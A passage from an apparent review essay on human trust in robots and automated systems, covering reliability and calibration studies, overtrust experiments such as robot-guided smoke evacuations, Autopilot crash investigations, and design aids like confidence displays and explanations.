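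No single level of reliability seems to mark the point where trust collapses, because so much depends on the kind of fault. Some studies found such a point, but Lee and See report estimates of 90, 70 and 60 per cent for different systems.

### Confidence in the machine and in oneself

Trust best explained operators' use of the controllers when combined with their confidence in their own manual control. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the doctoral thesis behind several of the plant results, used both to model operators' use of three automatic controllers. The model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation. These figures reflect more than trust, because the model also included self-confidence and each operator's bias towards automatic or manual control. A further experiment linked these biases to general attitudes towards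 automation.

Even perfectly calibrated trust can therefore lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a robot succeeds in 92 per cent of handovers and Carl in 90 per cent. If Carl knows the robot's figure but believes he succeeds 98 per cent of the time, he will carry the cups himself. People seem to make this mistake. Lee and See describe a study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people were more confident in themselves than in an automatic system that the researchers had based on those people's own behaviour and that performed exactly as well as they did. In a study of car navigation, the system's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one.

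The plant operators also gave up automatic control more readily than manual control. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, report that operators switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible. When disturbances affected manual control, very few switched to automatic, and some kept manual control until the plant failed catastrophically. Overconfidence may explain this, but so may the difficulty of judging an automatic controller while it is off.

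It isn't clear how widely the comparison between trust and self-confidence applies. Lewis and colleagues note that a later experiment with a higher level of automation did not reproduce the result. Operators who do less by hand may have less reason to compare the machine with themselves.

### Does faith come before experience?

The finding that people start with faith in a machine also comes from the 1996 experiments. At the start, faith best predicted operators' overall trust, followed by dependability and then predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had expected.

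In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021; the first author is not John Lee) tried to replicate this result. They followed the original procedure with undergraduates, who trained on a simulated pasteuriser and then operated it through various errors. Dependability, not faith, was the best predictor of trust at the start, and it remained so throughout. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 1996 study and records it as failed.

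The failure is evidence against a fixed order, whether it begins with predictability or with faith, but not against the finding, supported by several experiments, that faults reduce trust. Unlike the original operators, the 2021 participants used automatic control more often than manual control. This gave them more chance to see whether the automation was dependable, which may be why they judged it by its dependability from the start. Lee and See's view that people base their trust on whatever information they have fits both studies, but they give it little support because it could fit either result.

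### When a robot becomes less reliable

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) tested whether findings from industrial plants, which are highly structured, also hold for robots, which often work in less structured places. Participants handled a robot in scenarios difficult enough that they had to use its autonomy, and they could switch between autonomy modes. The robot became unreliable at different times in different runs. These drops in reliability affected participants' trust, when and how often they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed.

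The study also found that participants tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. When a person shares control of a robot and it hits a wall, they may find it hard to tell whose mistake caused the crash. Someone who steers badly might trust a good robot too little, and a skilled driver who keeps correcting a bad robot might trust it too much. The plant operators could more easily tell their own mistakes from the controller's, because the task separated what they set from what the controller delivered.

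The timing of a failure also affects trust, but a questionnaire at the end of a run can miss the effect. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured trust while the robot was running. Early drops in reliability lowered trust during the run, but ratings taken afterwards did not show this. Suppose Ruth rates her trust in a cup-delivering robot in each of four rounds. She gives it 4, 6, 8 and 8 when it fails early, and 8 every time when it doesn't. A questionnaire after the last round would give 8 in both cases, although her trust averaged 6.5 when the robot failed early. Her lower trust in the early rounds may have led her to carry many cups that the robot could have delivered.

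Holly Yanco confirms in *Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides on this research, that early drops in performance affected trust during the run differently from middle or late ones. Yanco also warns that people give extra weight to the beginning and end of an experience when they look back on it. First impressions also mattered in other work that Lee and See review, where people trusted and used a system less if it started out unreliable, even after it improved.

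In the 2013 experiment, feedback about how confident the robot was changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, but not how much they trusted it. According to Yanco, they divided control better but had a higher workload and switched modes more often, so a robot should give such feedback only when it is failing. However, according to a summary of the wider research project on Grantome, a website about research grants, status feedback can improve trust. If the aim is for people to rely on a robot appropriately, the experiment's result is good even though their trust didn't change.

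According to the same summary, operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation. They may have noticed fewer of its mistakes, or felt that they had no choice but to depend on it. Either way, the finding is worrying because the extra trust didn't come from better performance.

### Performance compared with appearance and personality

Hancock and colleagues combined the results of robot studies published up to 2010 to compare the influences on trust. They found 29 relevant studies, of which 10 had usable correlations and 11 had usable experimental comparisons. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. For experiments, they used Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

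*Evolving Trust in Robots*, a larger update, followed in 2021. The table's correlations come from *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, which uses them to test a computer model.

| Influence on trust | Correlation, 2011 | Cohen's d, 2011 | Correlation, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Robot's attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Human factors | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.22 to 0.27 |
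| Environment | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.17 to 0.27 |

Performance ranks first in every column, which is encouraging for calibration. But the 2011 experimental figures for performance and human factors each come from only two studies, so the human factors figure is weak evidence about whether personality or training matters. Hancock and colleagues attribute the weak results for human factors partly to a lack of research. The 2021 figures are based on much more data, although *Agent-Based Simulation* gives the total as 69 studies in one place and 142 in another.

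"Attributes" is also a broader category than appearance. In 2011 it included a robot's personality and how close it stood to people, as well as how human it looked. The 2021 version also covers transparency and predictability, according to the simulation paper. Predictable behavior may be a good reason to trust a robot more, but a friendly face is not. Neither the correlation of 0.45 nor the 2011 figure of 0.03 therefore measures how much looks alone mislead people.

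Even a correlation of 0.60 accounts for only 36 per cent of the variation in trust, and we can't tell from it whether people trusted the robots too much or too little. Nearly all the studies in the 2011 analysis asked people how much they trusted the robot only once, after the interaction. Hancock and colleagues called for research comparing people's perceptions of robots with what the robots can do.

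According to *Agent-Based Simulation*, the 2021 analysis also found that failures reduce trust about one and a half times as much as successes increase it. To see how this could affect calibration, suppose each success moves trust 10 per cent of the way towards 1, and each failure moves it 15 per cent of the way towards 0. Trust will then hover around 0.86 for a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and around 0.50 for one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If trust really worked this way, people with long experience of a robot would slightly undertrust it, and more so if it was mediocre. The calculation assumes that they see every failure. People who miss one, such as a nurse who leaves the bay before the spill, don't lower their trust in response.

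### Repeated failures and robots that admit them

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, published in 2026, tested whether a robot loses less trust if it fails the same way each time. Each of 54 people solved six Tangram puzzles, which involve fitting flat shapes together to make a figure, with a robot that placed four of the seven pieces. The researchers made the robot fail in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding a piece. One group saw the same failure three times, and the other saw each failure once.

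Varied failures reduced trust and the robot's perceived intelligence more than repeated ones did. For perceived intelligence, the difference was clearest at the second failure, when the group that saw varied failures first learned that the robot had more than one problem. Both groups saw three failures, so the number of failures can't explain the result. The result fits what Muir and Moray found in the plant. A person can watch for a gripper that always slips, but someone who has seen three different failures has reason to think a fourth kind may follow.

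It is hard to say which group's trust was better calibrated. The robot had trouble with 3 of its 24 pieces and 3 of the 6 puzzles, so its success rate was 87.5 per cent by piece but 50 per cent by puzzle. A participant who cared about finishing each puzzle smoothly would have reason to trust it less than one who counted pieces.

The robot also either ignored its failures, said that something might have gone wrong, or explained what had happened. Participants rated it higher when it acknowledged or explained a failure than when it ignored one, particularly after planning and grasping failures. Some of this extra trust was probably deserved. A robot that reports a possible error lets its partner know when to check, and the robot that explained its failures also acted to correct planning and grasping failures, so it did the job better.

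But both aware versions of the robot also apologised, and the unaware one did not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of useful information from the effect of an apology. An apology without a warning or correction wouldn't make the robot any less likely to fail. If people trusted the robot more because it apologised, their trust might match its performance less closely.

### What a short experiment can show

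Short experiments are well suited to showing that a failure causes a loss of trust, because the researcher decides when the robot fails, keeps everything else the same and compares people who saw different failures. On a real ward, a nurse's trust might fall in the same week as the robot's performance for another reason, such as tiredness or a colleague's complaint about the robot.

Experiments are much less informative about rare failures. If a robot fails once in 1,000 handovers, about 94 per cent of participants in a 60-trial experiment like Lee and Moray's would see no failure. Researchers therefore make machines fail far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Participants who have learned to expect a fault every few minutes may watch more closely than a nurse who has not seen one for months.

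Few studies last long enough to show where trust ends up. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee note that studies of trust within teams typically last only hours or days, and they question the assumption that people's trust converges over time. On a long mission, small early differences might instead lead people to quite different levels of trust.

Trust can also rise over time without any improvement in the machine. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites a study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people came to trust a small humanoid robot more over several sessions, although its error rate stayed constant. It also cites one by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics workers came to trust an imperfect planning system as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and adjust them. The logistics workers may well have been correcting for having trusted the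 system too little at first, since they had learned how to get better results from it. The people using the humanoid robot may simply have grown used to its errors. Trust ratings would rise in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people at each session how often they expected the robot to fail.

The stakes in a laboratory are usually low as well. None of the failures in the Tangram task could hurt anyone, so the drop in trust they caused may be a poor guide to how trust changes when a robot's arm hits a patient. Lower ratings also do not always change behaviour. Lewis and colleagues describe research in which a robot's errors made people rate it as less reliable and trustworthy but did not affect whether they followed its advice.

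## Why do people rely on robots more than performance warrants?

People who see a robot fail usually trust it less afterwards, but they may still do what the robot tells them. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Paul Robinette and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known example, an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which people followed a robot out of a smoky building minutes after some of them had watched it lose its way.

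### Following a robot through smoke

The team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, and did not tell them about any emergency. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the volunteers expected to follow a robot to a conference room, where they would answer questions about an article. The researchers also said they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room.

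In the main experiment of Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led 26 people, one at a time, to a conference room. It took 13 of them straight there, but led the other 13 into the wrong room first and drove in a circle twice. While each person was reading in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the person came out, the robot was lit up in red and pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 people followed the robot, even though the doorway they had come in by was marked with exit signs.

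This surprised the researchers, partly because people in real fires often ignore a nearby exit and leave by the entrance they know. The researchers then ran smaller tests with worse robots.

| What the robot did | People | What they did in the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Led them straight to the room | 13 | All followed it |
| Took a roundabout route | 13 | All followed it |
| Broke down or became immobilised | 10 | 9 followed it, 1 used the marked exit |
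| Pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture | 6 | 2 went in, 2 stayed with the robot, 2 used the marked exit |

The figures for the dark room come from Gizmodo Australia, and those for the ten people in the row above follow from the totals Robinette gave R&D World. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), a later account by the same group, reports one fewer person leaving by the marked exit.

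The first 26 people may have been right to follow the robot. The smoke was in the hallway they had come through, and they could reasonably suppose that a robot built for emergencies had directions to a safer exit. They had seen it lead someone to a meeting room, well or badly, but had never seen it choose an exit, so nobody could say how much trust that choice deserved.

The dark room is a better test of overtrust, because people could see that the robot was sending them somewhere unpromising and they already knew another way out. But the test had only six participants. Two of them went in, so the share among people in general could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 78 per cent. The two who stayed beside the robot are hard to classify, since they may have been waiting for better instructions. All six said afterwards they would not trust the robot again.

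Everyone in both groups followed the robot, so the main experiment also can't show whether the roundabout trip reduced people's trust by too little to change what they did. It had no group that met the smoke without a robot, so it is unclear how many people would have walked away from the smoke and found the back exit on their own.

### A failure that did reduce reliance

The same researchers got a different result in an online simulation, reported in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017). They asked participants to find their way out of a maze-like virtual building. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot went directly to the exit, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit. It behaved the same way in both rounds, but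 participants did not know that it would.

In one version, participants could earn a one-dollar bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the other, they saw an on-screen emergency message and had to get out in time to "survive". The table covers people who had used the robot in the first round.

| Second round | Bonus version | Emergency version |
|---|---|---|
| Used the robot again after good guidance | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
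| Used the robot again after poor guidance | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Said they trusted it after good guidance | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Said they trusted it after poor guidance | 24 of 60 | 21 of 60 |

The last figure leaves out one person who reported trusting the robot *not* to find the exit.

Poor guidance reduced stated trust by a similar amount in both versions, but it affected use much more in the emergency. In the bonus version, 20 of the 42 people who went back to a bad robot did not say they trusted it. Their comments partly explain why they went back. Twelve were curious about what the robot would do, and others thought a poor guide was better than none.

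The maze also allows a rough check on whether using the robot was sensible. Before the bonus version began, participants saw examples in which people with a good robot earned about a dollar, people with a bad one earned nothing, and people on their own earned about 50 cents. Using the robot again therefore made financial sense only for participants who thought it was more likely than not to do well the second time. A person might think so after a single failure, and a few said they did. But money mattered less to the curious participants than the experimenters had assumed, and only about half of all participants ranked it as their main motive.

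People were also more cautious from the start when the stakes seemed higher. About 85 per cent chose the robot in the first round of the bonus version, compared with 70 per cent in the emergency version. Some who refused said they would not trust a machine with their survival. However, the story was not the only difference between the two versions, because the emergency robot also had arms and a sign.

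A failure put off half the people in the virtual emergency but nobody in the main experiment in the real building. The robots' jobs may partly explain the difference. The robot in the maze failed at the same job it was about to repeat, while the robot in the building failed at finding a meeting room and then had to indicate an exit. But the change of job can't be the whole explanation, because Wagner and colleagues describe another simulation in which trust and use both dropped sharply even though the robot first took people to a meeting by a roundabout route and then offered to guide them out in an emergency.

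A more promising explanation is that the simulations asked people whether they wanted the robot's help, which reminded them that they could refuse and gave them time to remember its earlier mistake. In the real building, people opened a door, saw smoke and a brightly lit robot pointing in a direction, and went that way without being asked. No experiment has yet varied the question alone, and the real building also differed in having real smoke and a physically present robot.

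### Doing what a faulty robot asks

The gap between stated trust and behaviour also appears outside emergencies. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) invited 40 people to lunch at a "friend's" house, where they found a domestic robot but not the friend. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for others it carried out the wrong command and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The robot then asked every participant to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and use the friend's laptop, for which it supplied the password.

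Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Their willingness depended more on the kind of request, particularly whether they could undo the result, than on the robot's faults. This suggests that they still gave some thought to consequences, and they seem to have thought more about what would happen to the letters or the plant than about the robot's record.

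It is uncertain how much the robot's record should have mattered. Participants in the faulty condition saw it drive in the wrong direction and misinterpret a command on a screen. The driving fault did not necessarily mean that the robot was wrong about whether its owner wanted the letters. The misinterpreted command was a fair reason for doubt, because the robot may also have misinterpreted what its owner said about them.

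Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, studied a more ordinary disagreement. They showed 176 people a video of a talking robot that manages a family's healthcare, filmed from the user's point of view. The robot announces that it is 4 o'clock and time for the user's medicine, but the user remembers the time as 5 o'clock. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 chose the robot's time, 53 chose the user's, and ten gave a different answer.

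Wang and colleagues see a tendency towards overtrust in these answers, but the video does not show which time was right. People do forget when to take their pills, and a robot that keeps a schedule may well remember better. The participants had only a report of someone else's memory to compare with the robot's. Of the 63 who thought the user had most likely made a mistake, 55 followed the robot, which is consistent with what they believed.

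The other participants' choices are more puzzling. Thirty-five thought the most likely cause was a fault in the robot or its information, yet 16 of them chose 4 o'clock. Another 35 thought somebody else had changed the robot's settings, and 12 of them also chose 4 o'clock. In total, 28 of these 70 people chose the robot's time while suspecting the robot or its data. Some of them may still have been consistent. Someone might think a malfunction was the most likely single cause, at 40 per cent, but that there was a 60 per cent chance of other causes that would make 4 o'clock correct. A partner might also have changed the time because a doctor had changed the prescription.

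Some of the robots answered the user's doubt by giving details of their records, which affected what people believed had happened. Half the participants blamed the user when the robot explained nothing, but only 22 per cent did when it gave details, and 35 per cent then thought somebody else had altered the schedule. But the explanation made no statistically significant difference to which time people chose. People who followed the robot trusted its performance only slightly more than those who didn't (4.7 against 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 7), and that difference was not significant either. A hospital that surveyed trust in such a robot could therefore learn very little about who would take a pill at the wrong time.

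### Obedience to the experimenter

People in a laboratory often do strange things because they assume the researchers want them to. Salem's team looked for this in participants' explanations of their actions and reported the results in a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*. Eight of the 40 mentioned the experiment or said they would not normally have behaved that way. Twenty-six gave answers the researchers labelled "autopilot mode", such as saying they had followed instructions without questioning them. Six expressed regret.

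Some participants compared their behaviour to Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks because a scientist told them to. Others saw the robot as an extension of the researcher who had programmed it, and may reasonably have trusted the university not to let them ruin a stranger's post. The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* announced that the vast majority of people will blindly follow a robot's requests. The participants' explanations support a weaker conclusion, because eight of them mentioned being in an experiment as a reason without being asked about it directly.

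Robinette's volunteers may have had the same reason to obey, since they knew the study was testing the robot's guidance, among other things. The alarm and smoke may not have convinced them that the test was over.

People who don't know they are in an experiment can't be obeying an experimenter. Serena Booth studied such people at Harvard, using a robot that waited outside a locked student residence and asked passers-by to let it in. According to Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, individuals let it in 19 per cent of the time and groups 71 per cent. When the robot posed as a food delivery, individuals let it in about 80 per cent of the time. Of the 15 people who said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in.

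So people comply with robots outside the laboratory too, sometimes despite their own suspicions. But a lone passer-by usually refused a robot that gave no reason for its request, which suggests that compliance rates near 100 per cent depend a good deal on the setting. Opening a door for a robot also differs from following its directions, because the passers-by were helping the robot and did not need it to be competent. "Overtrust" here would therefore mean misjudging the robot's purpose.

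### Feeling safe, or seeing no alternative

Someone who thinks a fire is fake risks nothing by following a bad guide. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, report that participants found the smoke experiment confusing but rated its realism low. Several told the researchers that they had dismissed the danger as part of the study. Others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. However, Wagner and colleagues note that people followed the robot whether or not they said the emergency had seemed realistic.

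Making an experiment frightening enough to settle the matter would be unethical, so we don't know whether people in real danger would examine a robot's directions more carefully, as they seemed to in the virtual emergency, or less carefully. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner describes people in emergencies as tense, confused and pliable, and likely to react to a robot without considering its performance. He also mentions a simulated evacuation by Boukas and colleagues in which only about 12 per cent of evacuees followed a robot, so simulated emergencies do not reliably produce Robinette's result.

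People may also have followed the robot because they noticed nothing else. Few of Robinette's participants remembered seeing the exit sign, and many had looked almost entirely at the robot. Wagner and colleagues see this as a serious problem for calling the behaviour trust. They define trust as a belief that somebody will reduce a risk one has chosen to take, and a person who sees only one way out has not chosen to take a risk. When participants were asked afterwards whether they had trusted the robot, 81 per cent answered that following it meant they had. They seem to have inferred their trust from their behaviour, in which case their answers add no independent evidence of it.

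*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a newer experiment designed to address several of these problems together. Participants tour two university buildings in virtual reality with a robot guide. In the first building, they wander freely for two minutes while the robot follows them, and they learn that they may use any exit. In the second, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. The robot then gives a series of bad recommendations, finally trying to lead the participant towards the gunman and away from exits that other people are using to escape.

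Since participants can explore freely, they are less likely to follow the robot because they think the simulation requires it. In a comparison group, the robot announces an emergency and switches off, so the researchers can see how many people would hide or run the wrong way without advice. The smoke experiment lacked this comparison. The headset also records where people look, which should show whether those who followed the robot had noticed the exits. Following the robot still would not prove that someone overestimated it, since a terrified person may follow anyone. A direct test would be to stop participants just before they move and ask how likely they think the robot is to lead them to safety, although the question might make them more careful.

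### Cues that have little to do with performance

Some features of a robot encourage people to trust or obey it without making it any better at its job. For example, Booth's robot was four times as successful with people on their own when it posed as a delivery robot. Physical presence may have a similar effect. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the bin when a robot in the room asked them to, but not when it asked by video. *Overtrusting robots* suggests that people place a different kind of trust in a human-like robot than in an industrial arm.

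Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, tested the effects of a social cue, attentiveness, separately from those of performance. Eighty students each took turns with a robotic dog searching an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a two-word code. A competent dog found cubes with the right symbols, while an incompetent one often went to useless cubes or missed good ones. An attentive dog followed the student around, danced when the student found a useful cube and hung its head when the cube was useless. An inattentive dog waited at a distance and did not react.

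Students who worked with an attentive but incompetent robot dog reported about as much trust in its ability as students who worked with a competent one. When the dog was inattentive, incompetence reduced trust substantially. The dog's dance did not help anyone find a cube, so it was no reason to expect the dog to search well. In an earlier study by the same group, people said that a robot's attentive gestures had made it seem capable of complex tasks. They apparently took the gestures as information about how the robot worked and drew a false conclusion about what it could do.

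The experiment shows that attentiveness can raise trust that performance doesn't support. It doesn't show that attentiveness makes people rely on the dog more, because the dog took its turn whatever the student thought of it, and the student checked every cube. The effect may depend on the kind of robot and the kind of judgement. In Wang and colleagues' study, a robot that greeted the user, remembered earlier conversations and showed sympathy got no more trust or compliance than one that did none of this. Their participants only watched a video, while Manor's spent time with an animal-like machine that responded to their own successes.

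Some of these experiments separate the possible explanations better than others. Manor and colleagues can attribute extra trust to attentiveness because they varied it independently of competence. Booth can rule out obedience to an experimenter. In the experiments with smoke and with the faulty domestic robot, people may have gone along with the robot because of overtrust, obedience, a feeling of safety or, in the smoke experiment, because they saw no alternative. Both experiments still show that people's behaviour may hardly change after a robot makes errors, so it is risky to expect users to protect themselves from a bad robot.

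### From a ship's autopilot to partly automated cars

Accidents involve real danger, which laboratory studies can't reproduce. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the Royal Majesty did not notice the danger they were in. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the ship's grounding near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, in June 1995. The cable to its satellite-navigation antenna had separated within an hour of leaving Bermuda. The receiver then began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current. Small letters on a display were almost the only sign of the change. The ship ran aground about 34 hours after leaving port (Lee and See say it drifted for 24 hours), some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.

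A second, independent radio-navigation receiver on the bridge was working properly, but the officers did not compare its positions with the first. One officer failed to see a buoy that should have been there but told the captain he had seen it. The board named the officers' overreliance on the automated system as part of the probable cause, together with poor training, poor design and that officer's failure to act on warning signs. Because the navigation system had normally been accurate, the officers' trust may have been about right for an average voyage, but it was far too high for this one. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked temporal specificity.

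A car that steers, accelerates and brakes while its driver supervises is in effect a robot that carries people. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) describes emergencies and self-driving cars as two areas where overtrust may soon cause harm. The US National Transportation Safety Board has investigated several fatal crashes involving cars that drivers were meant to supervise. In May 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry near Williston, Florida. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the journey, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The Board blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way, and the car's driver for not paying attention because of relying too much on the automation. It also criticised the design for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not intended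 it.

A crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 is closer to the smoke experiment. A Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane and hit a barrier, killing the driver, who had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. He had told family and friends that the car had veered towards the same place before, so he knew about the fault, much as half of Robinette's participants knew that their guide got lost. Yet this knowledge did not keep him attentive enough to take over.

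### Names, advertising and what drivers expect

The name of a driving system can also lead people to trust it before they have seen how well it works. In 2019, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked more than 2,000 drivers about five partly automated systems, giving them only the names. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the others. Most of these drivers had never used the system, so their answers reflect what they inferred from the name rather than experience with it.

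In 2022 the institute published a survey of about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems. Fifty-three per cent of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating the car as self-driving, as did 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. None of the three cars could drive itself. Super Cruise had the highest figure despite having a less suggestive name than Autopilot, so a name is at most part of the explanation. Super Cruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads while a camera monitors their eyes. People who already like the idea of a self-driving car may also be more likely to buy one system than another.

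Regulators nevertheless now regard the names as a safety issue. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation of Autopilot and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It also said the name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control. In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled consumers by marketing its cars with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". By then Tesla had added "Supervised" to the second name.

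A legal finding that an advertisement is misleading concerns its message. It doesn't establish how many owners believed the advertisement, or how many of those who did would have watched the road if the system had a different name.

### What accident reports cannot show

The federal investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use and analysed 467 of them in detail. In 211 of these, the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and in 145 it left the road where the surface was slippery. Only the first group is fairly direct evidence that drivers were not watching, and even there the cause might be boredom rather than too much trust. Supervising a machine that rarely needs help is tiring, and a driver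 who knows its limits well can still stop paying attention.

Investigators can't tell from crash records alone how dangerous inattention is. They also need to know how often drivers look away when nothing happens. Suppose the driver was looking away in 60 of 100 crashes. If drivers using the system look away for 5 per cent of an ordinary journey, an hour of looking away is about 28 times as dangerous as an hour of watching, but if they look away for 60 per cent, it is no more dangerous.

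The same gap makes it impossible to tell from crash reports whether overtrust is common. A few hundred inattentive drivers would be a large share of a thousand users but a tiny share of a million. Salem and colleagues repeat a newspaper's estimate that 300,000 car accidents in Britain were connected with satellite-navigation devices, and attribute these to people following the directions too closely. That figure can't show whether people trust the devices too much without the number of journeys made with them and the number of accidents drivers have while reading paper maps.

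Crash reports also leave out the times when a driver distrusted the car at the right moment and took over, and the crashes that the system prevented. It is hard to use them to rank manufacturers, because a car that automatically transmits data about its crashes will produce more reports than one that doesn't. They also include almost no cases of undertrust, since a driver who never switches the system on won't appear in reports of its failures, even if the system would have braked in time for a child the driver didn't see.

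## Can design bring trust closer to performance?

To calibrate trust, a design has to bring each person's trust closer to what the machine can do. It should lower the trust of a driver who thinks Autopilot can drive the car alone, and raise Carl's trust in the ward robot when it works with patients who are sitting up.

Wischnewski and colleagues sort the methods in their 96 studies by when the user receives them. Descriptions and training come before the work; warnings, confidence displays and explanations come during it; and feedback on performance comes afterwards. These methods had mixed results. People who got no help usually trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones, but in some studies they trusted the unreliable ones too much and the reliable ones too little.

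### Showing the robot's record

Showing users a robot's success rate gives them the number their trust should match. Sheidlower and colleagues also tested which information helps people predict whether a robot will succeed. Before each household task, their 101 participants saw some combination of four facts: the robot's estimated success rate at the task, its success rate at a similar task, its most likely way to fail, and a way it had failed at the similar task.

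Each of these facts made participants feel better informed, but only the estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions, to 61.9 per cent correct. Afterwards, though, 84 per cent of them called the success rate at the similar task useful, a higher share than for any of the other three facts. A hospital that asked nurses whether they liked a display would therefore learn little about whether it improved their predictions.

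The robot's "estimates" were success rates from tests of the same task, which the researchers presented as the robot's own. Participants probably did better with them because the figure applied to the task in front of them, so this result does not show that a robot's own estimate is better than its record.

Descriptions of failures may also help people prepare for them. A nurse who knows that the robot usually fails by letting go of the cup too early can keep a hand underneath, even though she can't predict which cup it will drop.

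Accurate reliability figures can also help people tell good machines from bad ones. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which each participant supervised four drones that identified targets automatically. Participants could check the image before accepting an identification. For some participants all four drones were always right, while for others one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time. The researchers told half the groups how accurate each drone was.

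Participants without this information checked the drones about equally often whether or not one was faulty. Those who had it checked the faulty drone more than the other three and made more accurate decisions, so the information improved the match between trust and performance. But knowing about the faulty drone also made people check the three perfect drones more, and trust them less, than when all four were perfect. Participants who received both training and the information had the best checking rates and response times.

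### Displaying the robot's confidence

A success rate is an average over many attempts, while a confidence display shows an estimate of how likely the next attempt is to succeed. The ward robot could show 98 per cent beside a patient who is sitting up and 75 per cent beside one who is lying down. A nurse who followed the display would trust the robot more with the first patient than with the second.

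In several of the studies Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, displays of confidence or uncertainty helped people calibrate their trust. McGuirl and Sarter found that regularly updated reliability figures worked better than a fixed one. But some displays increased people's workload, and in one study unreliable displays led to overtrust.

The display therefore needs calibrating too. Of all the handovers for which the robot shows 90 per cent, about 90 per cent should succeed. If only 70 per cent do, the display will cause a nurse who believes it to overtrust the robot by 20 percentage points.

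People can sometimes correct for a false reliability figure. When Rechkemmer and colleagues gave participants such figures, the participants soon disregarded them and went by what they saw. That is reassuring when failures are common. But suppose a robot displays a reliability of 99.9 per cent and fails once in 200 handovers, five times as often as the display implies. A nurse who watches 100 handovers has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failure, so she has little chance of noticing that the figure is wrong.

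### Explaining what the robot is doing

Explanations are meant to help people judge whether there is a good reason for a robot's behaviour. They matter most when the robot does something unexpected, because a sensible change of plan can look like a fault.

Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Journey or the Destination* with 82 people, most of them students, on a simulated military mission. Participants followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. In a first, training mission, the robot took the planned route across a bridge. In the second mission, it turned off that route. It gave half the participants no explanation and told the other half that it had found a faster way because the river had dried up. The detour either got the team there two minutes early or ended in quicksand, which caused the mission to fail.

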